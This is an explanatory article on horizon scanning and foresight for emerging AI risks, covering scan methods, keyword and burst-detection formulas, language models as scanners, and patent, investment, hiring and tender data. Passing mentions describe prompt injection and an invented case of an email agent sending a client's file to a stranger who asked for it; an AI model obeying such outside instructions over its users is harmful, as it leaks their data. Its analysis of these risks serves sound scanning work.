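# Horizon scanning and strategic foresight for emerging AI risks

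## What horizon scanning is and how a scan works

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change, especially threats and opportunities that few people have noticed yet. Governments, companies and research institutes scan to gain time to prepare. Scanners read widely, record what looks new, sort their notes and report the most important findings to decision-makers. In AI, they look for things like an ability that AI systems lacked a year earlier, or a new kind of fraud. Much of what they find concerns emerging risks, which are new or changing hazards whose likelihood and harm nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

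### Scanning, forecasting and foresight

Many people use "horizon scanning" and "foresight" as synonyms. Kerstin Cuhls, of the German innovation-research institute Fraunhofer ISI, objected to this in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (2019). In her account, a scan identifies what is coming and supplies information about it. It usually comes at the start of a larger project, but it can run on its own, even automatically, and it doesn't include debate or strategy-making. Foresight always includes a scan, and debate is also part of it. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022) defines strategic foresight as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares and advises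 on public policy.

Forecasting is a third activity. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a Government Office for Science manual for British civil servants, contrasts it with futures work. Most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes.

Forecasters, horizon scanners and foresight teams approach the question of how capable AI will be in 2030 differently. A forecaster collects past measurements of AI performance, extrapolates the trend and gives an estimate with a range around it. A scanner looks for developments those measurements leave out, such as a few reports of office workers letting an AI system answer their email unsupervised. A foresight team accepts that progress could go several ways and asks what a ministry should do in each case. The OECD's *Exploring possible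 AI trajectories through 2030* takes the foresight approach, with four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerated progress.

The forecast's accuracy can be measured once the outcome is known, but the scenarios aren't offered as predictions, so their worth depends on whether they improved a decision. The Government Office for Science concedes that this is hard to prove afterwards. The methods also overlap in practice. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, which sets out a method for governments, includes crowdsourced forecasts among the materials for the scan.

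### From the oil crisis to the Day review

Igor Ansoff (1918–2002), a Russian-American mathematician and one of the founders of strategic management, introduced the idea of the weak signal to management. Ansoff (1975) began *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* by noting that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis of the 1970s had planning systems. He compared this to the paradox of surprise in war, which was already familiar to soldiers.

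Ansoff's remedy was to respond earlier, on worse information. Evidence tends to become clearer as an event approaches, but the time left to act shrinks, so a firm that waits for certainty may respond too late. In *Strategic issue management*, Ansoff (1980) later described two systems, one for strong signals and one for weak ones. Both respond to signals as they arrive, whereas ordinary strategic planning works in fixed periods. A recent appraisal, *Preparation not prediction* (2026), stresses that he cared much more about an organisation's readiness to detect and respond to change than about predicting the future.

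British officials were practising horizon scanning long before they agreed on what the term meant. Jon Day, a permanent secretary who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed the practice across government for the Cabinet Office. The *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012), which later official documents date to 2013 and call the Day review, found that practitioners used the term for one tool among several, while the senior officials they served used it for any thinking beyond the here and now. Day suspected that this confusion, together with a feeling that the work was too intangible to help policy, had contributed to the failure of earlier attempts to bring scanning into decisions.

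He settled on a definition of horizon scanning as the "systematic examination of information to identify potential threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities", which the Government Office for Science still uses in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025). It adds that the issues lie beyond the Parliamentary term and that the work should allow better preparation and feed into policy. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016), by 2016 the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, had final responsibility for the government's horizon scanning, and every Whitehall department did it in some form.

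Day's condition about the Parliamentary term fits AI badly. A British parliament lasts at most five years, and an official who took the condition literally would leave faster changes to somebody else. Fraunhofer ISI's *Generative AI has not surprised us* recounts that a 2019 scan for the European Commission identified chatbots and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) as coming topics. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three years later, in 2022.

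### Signals, trends, drivers and wild cards

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous piece of evidence that may or may not point to an important change. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 3*, a training text from the Canadian government's foresight unit, describes the evidence as perhaps one or two incidents or data points. A few blog posts about chatbots in 2019 would qualify. Signals that persist may establish a trend, a direction of change that can be followed over time, such as a steady rise in the number of chatbot users. A driver is a force that pushes trends along, as cheaper computing does for AI.

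Foresight practitioners use "wild card" for a sudden, unlikely event with very large effects, such as a war that stops the supply of advanced chips. The term is easy to confuse with "weak signal", and some definitions add to the confusion. Policy Horizons Canada describes weak signals as developments with an unknown or low probability and a potentially high impact, which would also cover most wild cards. It seems more useful to separate the two by what exists today. Scanners can already observe and record a weak signal, but they have to imagine a wild card because it has not happened yet. A scan that only collects evidence will therefore be poor at identifying wild cards, so teams that worry about them also need to spend time imagining such events.

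### The steps of a scan

Fraunhofer ISI's *Horizon Scanning* divides the work into scoping, scanning and sensemaking. A closer look gives seven steps.

A scan begins with a scoping question, which sets how widely and how far ahead the team will look. The Government Office for Science gives the example of a project on the future of the car. Its team will probably miss changes in other kinds of transport. A team studying "mobility" would catch those changes but would have far more material to review. Similarly, a team that scans for "risks from chatbots" has little reason to record an AI system that writes and runs its own programs.

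The next step is the search. Policy Horizons Canada distinguishes open scanning, which has no set target and comes mostly near the start, from directed scanning, which follows up particular points later. Guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists academic articles, news, blogs and early research reports as sources, along with interviews and workshops. Checklists such as PESTLE (political, economic, societal, technological, legislative, environmental) prompt readers to look beyond their own subject. Fraunhofer ISI also recommends fringe sources, which the field has not yet accepted. Software can do part of the reading.

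The later steps of a scan depend on recording what it finds. Saylor Academy's *The Scanning Process*, a teaching text, compares the first notes to raw diary entries. After making one, the researcher looks for more observations that support it. A usable note would give the date, the source and a line on why the observation might matter, so that a colleague can judge it months later.

Next the team groups its notes into themes and considers how the themes relate. According to the New Zealand guidance, there is more than one way to do this, and a team can choose clusters for their relevance to policy or for their novelty. The choice can send the same item to different departments. A report of a criminal who used AI to imitate a relative's voice, for example, could go under fraud, advances in speech software or the care of old people.

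Prioritising reduces the clusters to a number that somebody can act on. Teams often ask experts to rate the clusters, sometimes through a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers several rounds of questionnaires. Interpretation means working out what would follow if a signal grew. One common tool is the futures wheel, a structured form of brainstorming in which a group maps the impacts of a change and the connections between them.

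Finally, the team passes on its findings as a briefing, a report or an entry in a risk register, an organisation's list of its risks and their owners. The Government Office for Science advises against simply presenting decision-makers with a final report, and recommends involving them early. According to Wikipedia's *Horizon scanning*, a 2013 systematic study of 23 programmes that scan for new health technologies found a common set of phases, which likewise starts with identifying the users.

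The 2019 scan for the European Commission followed most of these steps. Software sorted hundreds of thousands of entries from science and technology sources and discarded 90% of them as mainstream. The team grouped the rest into themes, reviewed every theme by hand, and checked the results through conversations with experts and a Delphi survey. The scan produced a list of 100 possible breakthroughs and took almost two years, whereas the Government Office for Science estimates that a basic intelligence-gathering exercise can be done in about six weeks.

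### Who scans

Government bodies do much of this work. Prítyi and colleagues describe Policy Horizons Canada, which had more than 40 full-time staff at the time, as one of the largest public foresight organisations in the world. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Prime Minister's Office. Australian and New Zealand agencies have shared a scanning service and database since 2004. Estonia's Foresight Centre, a think tank within the parliament, returns to its scenarios after some years to compare them with what happened. An outside institute has carried out regular scans for the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) since 2014, according to TAB's *Horizon scanning*.

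The broadest recent survey is the OECD's working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), which draws on 129 exercises run between 2020 and 2025 by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. It reports that practices vary, that early signals are hard to interpret and that robust standards are needed. The survey builds partly on Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which gathered 64 openly available technology scans from the same years, so the two collections are not independent.

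AI is a smaller part of this activity than news coverage might suggest. The OECD's summary of the 129 exercises does not give AI's share. It lists advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies, and mentions AI as a means of analysis. *Weak signals in science and technologies 2024* (2024), a scan by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has one chapter on AI and machine learning beside others on aerospace, transport and digital twins (computer models of physical objects). Scans of this kind look for promising technologies across fields. They may well record a new AI method and leave others to assess the harm it could do.

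### Why scanning is hard

Because important signals are rare, a scan can produce far more false alarms than hits. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a team receives 1,000 signals in a year and that 10 of them point to something that will matter. The team's filter catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. The result is 8 hits, 2 misses (hazards that the scan failed to flag) and 99 false alarms (flagged hazards that come to nothing). Precision, the share of flagged signals that turn out to matter, is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%.

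In general, if *p* is the share of all signals that matter, *s* the share of these that the filter catches and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Precision is low mainly because *p*, the share of signals that matter, is small. Even a filter that caught all 10 important signals would have a precision of only 9% if it still flagged 99 others. If 100 of the 1,000 signals mattered, the original filter would reach 47% unchanged.

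A team can try a stricter filter, or keep the loose one and add a second review by experts. The figures below are again invented.

| Method | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Stricter filter: catches 50%, wrongly flags 2% | 5 | 5 | about 20 | about 20% |
| Original filter, then a review that drops 1 hit and 79 false alarms | 7 | 3 | 20 | about 26% |

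The stricter filter produces 79 fewer false alarms but 3 more misses. On these numbers, it is better only if a miss does less damage than about 26 wasted inquiries. That seems very unlikely for a hazard that could kill people, so the loose filter is the better choice there. But a minister who receives 99 empty warnings along with 8 good ones will probably stop reading, and then the good ones are lost too. The second look can prevent this if the experts judge well and somebody pays them to read all 107 flagged signals. This is a large part of the case for separating search from prioritising.

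Generative AI is an example of what a strict filter can miss. Fraunhofer ISI reports that in 2021 a large study of scientific publications by Liu and colleagues dropped "generative AI" and "chatbots" from its list of relevant AI fields because it found too few papers on them. The 2019 scan had kept both. The comparison is a little unfair because Liu and colleagues wanted to map existing research, not scan for the future. It also comes from the team behind the 2019 scan, and one success among 100 listed breakthroughs is little evidence of the list's precision. The team did not look further at the 90% of entries that its software rejected, so nobody knows what that filter missed.

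People also filter out signals. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* (2023) that many organisations scan for weak signals but most then dismiss them as anomalies. Policy Horizons Canada attributes this to signals not fitting people's plans and mental models, and adds that colleagues often think people who attend to improbable developments are crazy or wasting their time.

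A real team cannot fill in the table above while it is scanning, because it does not know which of its signals are the 10 that matter. Hindsight helps only partly, because a warning that leads someone to prevent the harm looks the same from outside as a false alarm.

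## Finding weak signals in news, research papers and other texts

News reports, research papers and online complaints are easy to collect, and they often mention a new hazard before anybody has statistics on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025), Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues describe a British health-security team that in 2018 spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. The team recorded each find in a database and then looked elsewhere for more information.

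### What a human scanner writes down

In August 2024 the British government published a form for this kind of record, *Horizon Scanning: template*, as one of its Futures Toolkit resources. Users may adapt it. The right-hand column below is an invented entry about office workers who let an AI system answer their email.

| Field | What the scanner enters | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Overarching question | The question behind the whole scan | How could AI systems that act on their own harm small firms? |
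| Topic | The issue, threat, opportunity or signal of change | Staff let an AI system answer email unchecked |
| Date and submitter | Date, name, organisation | 3 March, a named official, business ministry |
| Potential scale of impact | 1 (small) to 5 (large) | 4 |
| Certainty of outcome | 1 (low) to 5 (high) | 1 |
| Impact time horizon | For example, next 5 years or 10+ years | Next 5 years |
| PESTLE category | One of the six headings on the PESTLE checklist | Technological |
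| Description | What the item is about, how it bears on the question, why it matters, key evidence, links | At one accountancy firm the system sent a client's file to a stranger who asked for it |
| Sources and further reading | Where the evidence comes from | Two trade-press articles, one interview |
| Keywords | Search terms | Email, delegation, data leak |

A weak signal will nearly always get a low certainty score, so a team that multiplies impact by certainty will push its weakest signals to the bottom of the list. The invented item would get 4 points out of 25. It seems better to use impact to decide what to look into and certainty to decide how much more evidence to collect. The suggested time horizons are also coarse for AI, since "next 5 years" covers both a fraud spreading this month and a change in the job market in 2030. A team that scans for AI risks could set its horizons in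 months.

A finished scan presents broad subjects for policy debate rather than the single events that scanners enter in such forms. SAEGE (2026) published one such scan, *Horizon Scan: Emerging Ethical Issues for Policymakers*, on 12 October 2026. SAEGE is an EU-funded project that supplies evidence to the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission on science and new technologies. The scan's keywords include mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), technology sovereignty, rural development and spatial injustice. They also include digitalisation but not AI, so an official who searched for "AI" by keyword would probably miss the scan.

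SAEGE planned to find issues partly through social media trend analysis, web scraping (the automatic copying of web pages) and text mapping, and to condense them into briefs, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The call for proposals, also on CORDIS, required an "early alert" mechanism and quality controls for any use of AI.

### Counting words: the keyword emergence map

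The simplest machine methods count words. Yoon published the best-known of them, the keyword emergence map, in 2012 and applied it to web news. He built on the work of Elina Hiltunen, a Finnish futures researcher, who described a sign of the future in three dimensions: how visible it is, how far the issue behind it has spread, and what it means to the person who receives it. Yoon's method quantifies the first two dimensions.

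Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning and Weak Signal Analysis*, give the formulas. For a given term in period *j*:

degree of visibility = (*TF* / *N*) × (1 − *w* × (*n* − *j*))

degree of diffusion = (*DF* / *N*) × (1 − *w* × (*n* − *j*))

Here *TF* is the number of times the term occurs in the period, *DF* is the number of documents that contain it, *N* is the number of documents in the period and *n* is the number of periods. The weight *w*, usually 0.05, discounts older periods.

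Take the term "prompt injection", an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a text so that an AI system reading the text will follow them. Suppose that an analyst collects 1,000 articles about AI in each of four years and finds these invented counts:

| Year | Occurrences | Documents | Discount factor | Visibility | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.0034 | 0.00255 |
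| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.0072 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.0152 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.0400 | 0.0150 |

The analyst then takes the geometric mean of the three yearly growth ratios. For visibility this is the cube root of 0.0400 / 0.0034, or about 2.27, so visibility grew 127% a year. Diffusion grew 81% a year.

These rates mean little until the analyst compares them with those of other terms. The keyword emergence map plots each term's average frequency on the horizontal axis and its growth in visibility on the vertical axis. The medians of the two axes cut the map into four quadrants. With three more invented terms, the result is as follows:

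| Term | Average occurrences a year | Growth in visibility | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 17 | 127% | Weak signal (rare, growing fast) |
| Chatbot | 413 | 60% | Strong signal (frequent, growing fast) |
| Machine learning | 618 | 8% | Well known but not strong (frequent, growing slowly) |
| Expert system | 12 | 3% | Latent signal (rare, growing slowly) |
| Median | 215 | 34% | |

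A second map, the keyword issue map, does the same with document counts and diffusion. A term counts as a weak signal only if it falls in the weak quadrant of both maps. This protects against a single long article that repeats a phrase 40 times. However, *WISDOM* (2024) points out that the analyst also loses any term that is a signal on only one map.

The discount makes no difference to the labels when growth is a geometric mean, as it is here, because it multiplies every term's growth and the median by the same factor, so no term changes quadrant. Ebadi and colleagues nevertheless settled on 0.05 after trying several values, and Griol-Barres, Milla and Millet, in *System Implementation for the Detection of Weak Signals of the Future*, attribute the figure to a group of experts. The medians matter much more, because about half of all terms lie above the median growth rate in any year, even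 an uneventful one. The map will therefore nearly always show some weak signals. The label means that a term is growing fast compared with the others on the list, not that it points to something important.

Ebadi and colleagues tried the method on 21,590 publications about hypersonics (flight at more than about five times the speed of sound) from 1985 to 2020. A language model picked 500 keywords for each three-year interval, and the researchers removed duplicates and common words, leaving 4,366 terms. Senior scientists in the field then checked 442 extracted signals and sorted them into five categories. This is a reasonable test of whether the output makes sense to a specialist, but it gives little information about missed signals, because a rare term that was never in the top 500 could not appear on the map.

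Griol-Barres and colleagues applied the same formulas to AI, using 43,896 scientific papers, 1,843 New York Times articles and 48,913 tweets. They also tried to measure Hiltunen's third dimension, interpretation, by adding up the h-indexes (a citation measure) of the journals in which a word appears. This looks like a mistake for horizon scanning, because a word that circulates only among hobbyists or fraudsters scores zero, and a scanner of AI risks would want to know what those groups are discussing.

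### Bursts of attention

A yearly count can hide a sudden increase in reports within a single month. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) analyses the timing of individual documents instead. Kleinberg wanted a better way to organise his own email and noticed that his messages about grant proposals, of which there were more than a thousand, came in bursts.

His basic model has two states. In the normal state documents arrive slowly, and in the raised state they arrive faster. In each state the gap *x* between one document and the next follows an exponential distribution, with density *f*(*x*) = *α*e^(−*αx*), where *α* is the average number of documents per day. Between documents the model changes state with probability *p*. The analyst looks for the sequence of states with the lowest total cost:

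cost = *b* × ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) + the sum of −ln *f*(*x*) over all gaps

The first part adds a penalty for each of the *b* changes of state. The second part is large when the gaps fit the assumed rates poorly. Without the penalty, the model would switch to the raised state whenever two articles happened to appear close together.

Suppose that articles about AI voice fraud normally appear every 10 days (*α* = 0.1) and every 2 days during a burst (*α* = 0.5), and that *p* is 0.1. Each switch between states then has a penalty of ln 9, or about 2.20, so going up and coming back down adds 4.39. A one-day gap has a penalty of 2.40 in the normal state and 1.19 in the raised state, a saving of 1.21. Three one-day gaps in a row save only 3.63, less than the penalty for switching, but four save 4.84, so the model identifies a burst. A six-day pause in the middle does not end the burst, because its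 penalty is only 0.79 higher in the raised state than in the normal state, much less than the penalty for switching out and back in.

The example also shows that the newest bursts, which matter most to anyone scanning in real time, are the least reliable. At the end of the data, two one-day gaps are enough to produce a burst because the model has not yet applied the penalty for returning to the lower state. If articles then stop appearing, the optimal sequence no longer contains that burst.

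Kleinberg extended the model to an unlimited number of states with ever higher rates. Moving up from state *i* to state *j* carries a penalty of (*j* − *i*) × *γ* × ln *n*, where *n* is the number of gaps and *γ*, normally 1, controls how hard it is to move up. Moving down carries no penalty. In this version, a long, mild burst can contain shorter, sharper ones. He tried the model retrospectively on email, several decades of research paper titles and US State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2002, and found that the bursts matched recognisable episodes. Bursts measure attention, so a product launch or a celebrity lawsuit can produce one as easily as a new danger can.

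### Text mining in European and American government

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has used its text-mining tool, TIM, for regular scans. Its report for 2020 lists 75 individual weak signals in science and technology and 4 clusters of weak signals, which JRC staff found with text mining and clustering.

*A bibliometric based technique to identify emerging photovoltaic technologies* compared TIM's keywords with a list of solar technologies from specialists. The specialists' technologies were well represented among the most frequent keywords. Relatively established ones, such as dye-sensitised solar cells and the newer perovskites, were the easiest to detect, but scanners need the least help finding these. Names for the most novel technologies, such as hot carriers and ferroelectric cells, occurred much less often and gave weaker signals. Agreement with specialists is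 also a limited test, because it cannot reveal technologies that both TIM and the specialists missed.

In 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). It paid several teams to build software that would analyse scientific papers and patents in more than one language, nominate emerging technical areas and show the evidence for each. *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown et al., 2016) tested whether a Columbia University system could predict a technical term's later impact from recently published articles. The full text of the articles helped more than bibliographic data alone, and combining the two worked best. Comparing predictions with later outcomes is a harder test than asking experts whether a list looks sensible. But later prominence in the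 scientific literature is a poor proxy for harm, and the method only works for terms that already exist.

### Language models as scanners

Foresight practitioners have adopted generative AI quickly. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in some part of their work, according to the Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*. Between 60% and 69% used it for early research such as summarising material, scanning and clustering signals. Fewer used it to generate and challenge ideas, and only a handful had built it into the whole process, in some cases with AI agents that continuously collect and group information.

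The benefit respondents named most often was time efficiency (39%), followed by data processing and analysis (17%) and idea generation (12%). Only 7% named better quality and scope. They worried about shallow or untrustworthy output, the dominance of English-language and Western sources, and losing their own skill at spotting patterns. The OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, the full report on the survey, adds that access is uneven, particularly in the public sector, where data security rules and unclear guidelines restrict some teams.

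The survey is good evidence that scanners use these tools and like them for saving time, but not that the tools help them catch more hazards. No respondent compared scans done with and without AI, and the low figure for quality suggests that few saw better quality as the main gain.

Miles and colleagues, who worked on a Brazilian project about AI and infectious diseases, tested Microsoft's Copilot chatbot on the harder task of judging a signal. They told it that avian influenza had reportedly caused conjunctivitis in cattle, and asked whether this was a weak signal for human public health and, if so, what the implications were. Copilot never directly answered the first question, but responded as if the answer were yes, listing possible risks, further information to gather and preventive measures. It did better when asked about a rise in internet searches for conjunctivitis, beginning with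 other explanations for the rise.

This was an informal trial of a single chatbot, and current models are far more capable. The wording also encouraged the error, since "if so, what are the implications?" leads the model towards a yes, but people scanning for signals will often ask this way. A scanner that accepts every item as a signal filters nothing, so its precision is the share of important items in the pile, which was 1% in the earlier example with 1,000 signals. It would be safer to prompt the model for reasons the item is noise before asking about implications, and to include items the team knows are harmless so that somebody can count how many the model accepts.

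Language models seem better suited to narrower tasks. The UK Health Security Agency has used them on news from GDELT, a database of broadcast, print and web reports in over 100 languages. The models identify the disease or symptom in each report, along with the place and time, and help avoid counting the same event twice. A person can check each of these answers against the article, but has to wait to check a judgement about whether the event matters.

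Miles and colleagues also asked Copilot to simulate a panel of experts answering a question about the cause of future pandemics. A substantial minority of the simulated panel chose bacteria, whereas the project's real Brazilian experts overwhelmingly chose viruses. The researchers suggest discussing such differences in a workshop to guard against groupthink, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the simulated votes as evidence.

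### Hazards that have no name yet

Keyword methods start from words that writers already use. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. An analyst searching for the phrase in AI articles from the year before would have found nothing, although the weakness already existed. Yoon's growth rate cannot be calculated for a term that does not appear in the first period, because the formula would divide by zero. Before people settle on a name, they describe the same thing in different words, and each description may be too rare to detect.

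Names also change after they appear. *Keyword Cascade Plots*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of deep learning to show how hard it is to keep a list of keywords complete and stable. Relevant papers may mention multilayer perceptrons or autoencoders instead. Analysts who track keywords can therefore miss growth in a field whose vocabulary has changed, or mistake an old problem with a fashionable new name for a new one.

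Newer methods partly address these problems. According to *BERTrend* (2024), keyword maps miss the context around a signal and show only a single point in time. *BERTrend* instead groups documents by meaning and tracks how the groups change. *WISDOM* also maps topics rather than single words. Two reports that describe the same attack in different words can therefore be grouped together. However, a topic still needs enough documents to form, and one odd report may be placed in whichever existing topic it most resembles. *C-Unseen* (2026), which applies language-model reasoning to networks of linked people, things and events, finds a similar fault in an earlier method that assumes new events resemble old ones.

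Some early knowledge is never written down. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that AI systems work with what people have already expressed or recorded, while experienced professionals often sense trouble before they can put it into words. She doesn't test this claim, and experts have many hunches that turn out to be wrong. But the gap is still a good enough reason to phone people as well as read what they publish.

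The disease scanners of 2018 dealt with the naming problem by searching for rumours of undiagnosed illness, unusual events and large numbers of deaths, as well as for known diseases. They could notice an outbreak by its symptoms before any laboratory had identified the cause. A team scanning for AI risks could likewise search for complaints that a system sent a message nobody asked for, or obeyed a stranger. Language models make such searches easier than keywords do, because the analyst can describe an event in a sentence. The analyst still has to think of which symptoms to look for, and most of the complaints will be about ordinary software faults.

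## Patents, investment, hiring and procurement as early signals

To sell a new AI system, a company usually has to protect its invention, raise money and hire people, and a public body usually has to invite bids before buying one. These steps leave dated records, often before anyone writes about the system's hazards. According to the OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025), the German research ministry built a dashboard that displays publications, patents, start-ups and venture capital for more than 90 technologies.

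### Patents

A patent application names the applicant and inventors, describes the invention and carries a filing date. Patent offices add classification codes. Google's *Synthesis of speech from text in a voice of a target speaker* (2022) is an American patent on software that reads text aloud in a chosen person's voice. The European Patent Office's 2021 record under the same title has codes beginning with G10L 13, for speech synthesis, and G06N 3, for neural networks. An analyst could track voice cloning by counting applications with these codes, but the count would also include applications for satellite navigation voices, so most analysts add keywords.

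The same record lists 18 publications of this invention, from China, Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the international filing system. Together they form a patent family, and analysts count families to avoid counting the same invention more than once.

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. For example, Google first filed one application on 17 May 2018, and it became public on 21 November 2019.

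The UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) counted about 14,000 generative AI patent families published in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025 (*Patent Trends Update in GenAI*, 2026). The number rose by a factor of 2.7 in two years, but generative AI's share of all AI patent families rose by a factor of only 1.4, from 6.1% to 8.7%. The remaining factor of about 1.9 reflects growth in AI patenting overall. The share is therefore the better indicator of a change in what companies are working on.

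A single applicant can distort these counts. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, filed nearly 3,000 patent families in 2023 that became public in 2025. They make up about a sixth of the worldwide increase in 2025 and most of Japan's rise from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. It makes sense to recalculate any trend without its largest applicant.

The figures are also old. WIPO released the report on 14 July 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026). With an 18-month delay between filing and publication, applicants filed the 2025 families between about mid-2023 and mid-2024, two to three years before the report came out. An analyst who searches the patent databases directly avoids the wait for the report but not the 18-month delay. WIPO attributes the surge of 2024 and 2025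 largely to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which was already widely known by the time the surge appeared in the patent data.

Patent categories can also understate activity. WIPO's patent count for speech, voice and music fell in 2024, while companies were releasing voice-cloning tools. WIPO suggests this may be because developers now build voice systems on general language models, so the patents fall under text or other categories. Someone who tracked only the speech category might have concluded that interest in voice cloning was fading.

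Definitions of an AI patent vary, so comparisons are safer within one series. *Inventing AI*, by the patent-data company IFI Claims, counts 209,518 AI applications in 2025, whereas WIPO counts more than 435,000 patent families, partly from the same company's data. IFI Claims puts agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, at 9% of applications, up from 5% in its previous study. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), agentic applications in the United States rose 40% in a year and 62% over two years, which implies growth of only about 16% in the earlier year.

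### Investment

Deal databases record who invested in which company, when, and how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a series on private investment, based on deals collected by the data company Quid. The series covers AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. These companies received $344.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. Of this, $8 billion, or about 2%, went to AI agents.

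Dollar totals are a poor guide to new hazards because a few giant deals dominate them. OpenAI's $40 billion round accounted for 12% of the 2025 total, while 4,464 of the year's 5,505 deals were below $50 million. A start-up with an unusual and easily misused product would probably be funded through one of the small deals. Counting newly funded companies in each field seems better. For AI as a whole, that number rose 71%.

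James (2026), of the data company S&P Global, reports in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* that funding for generative AI companies halved to about $70 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic raised $65 billion of that, leaving about $5 billion for the other 17 deals. OpenAI had raised $120 billion in the previous quarter, so the difference between these two deals accounts for most of the fall.

The press reports large funding rounds within days, but small ones can take months to enter a database. Georgetown's CSET also compiles an investment series, which Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) republishes with a warning that the 2026 figure will probably rise. The series excludes government funding, companies' own research budgets and all firms listed on a stock exchange. A listed company like Google can therefore spend billions on agents without changing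 the series' totals, and a start-up that goes public is no longer counted. Quid's data leave out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

Investment data provide little information about safety. Stanford HAI's largest investment category, at $143.2 billion, combines infrastructure, models, research and governance, so readers cannot tell how much of it went to making systems safer.

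### Job advertisements

Employers have to tell applicants what they would work on. If a speech-software company advertises for engineers to connect its product to telephone networks, it probably plans to automate calls, and the advert may appear months before the product. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, collects adverts and identifies the skills in them. Analysts usually divide the number of adverts that mention a skill by the total number of adverts, so that a general hiring boom doesn't look like interest in one technology.

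According to Lightcast figures published by Stanford HAI, the number of American job adverts mentioning "agentic AI" rose from 151 in 2024 to 16,541 in 2025. Some of this 110-fold rise must come from a change in terminology, because the share of adverts mentioning chatbots or conversational AI fell. But the adverts did increase before agents were widely used. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, also reported by Stanford HAI, most respondents said their organisations did not use agents in most business functions.

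Job adverts can also point to thin safety staffing. Suppose a developer advertises 60 posts for building agents and 2 for testing their safety. An outsider could track the share of safety posts each quarter and ask questions if it fell as the products became more powerful. In 2025, 0.05% of American job adverts mentioned skills in AI ethics, governance and regulation, compared with 0.23% for AI agents. These national figures are weak evidence about the leading developers, which employ a tiny part of the workforce. Companies may also advertise safety work as "security engineering" or fill posts through personal contacts.

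Job adverts are public the day employers post them, although annual compilations come out months later. Some of the most important hiring happens without an advert. In July 2025, for example, Google hired key staff from Windsurf, which made code-generation software, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology.

### Public tenders

A public body that wants to buy a system normally publishes a notice with the purpose, the requirements and the deadline for bids. It later publishes the winner and often the price. The European Union publishes larger tenders on Tenders Electronic Daily, Britain uses Find a Tender, and American federal agencies use SAM.gov. The standard product codes mostly classify AI systems as software or IT services, so an analyst has to search the text of the notices for phrases such as "facial recognition" or "risk scoring" and count buyers by sector.

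Tenders can give early warning because buyers invite bids before they start using a system. Suppose a city's welfare office invites bids in March for software that ranks benefit claims by their risk of fraud. It signs a contract in September and starts using the software the following spring. Newspapers might report wrongly stopped payments a year after that. A horizon scanner could check in March whether the office required accuracy tests, a human decision before any payment stops and a way to appeal. The absence of those requirements would be a better indicator of likely harm than the purchase itself. The same check works for a police force buying face-matching software or a defence ministry buying software to help choose targets.

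Monitoring public tenders misses many purchases. Small contracts fall below the publication thresholds, defence ministries keep some tenders secret, and an agency can order AI through a broad contract it signed years earlier. A supplier can also add AI to software that an office already uses, or offer a free trial. Agencies also cancel some tenders, which produces false alarms.

### Voice cloning in all four series

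In March 2019, criminals imitated a German chief executive's voice by phone and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to send them €220,000. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) relied on the firm's insurer for details of the call. The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO's voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) called it the first reported case of its kind and reported that the criminals had used commercially available software.

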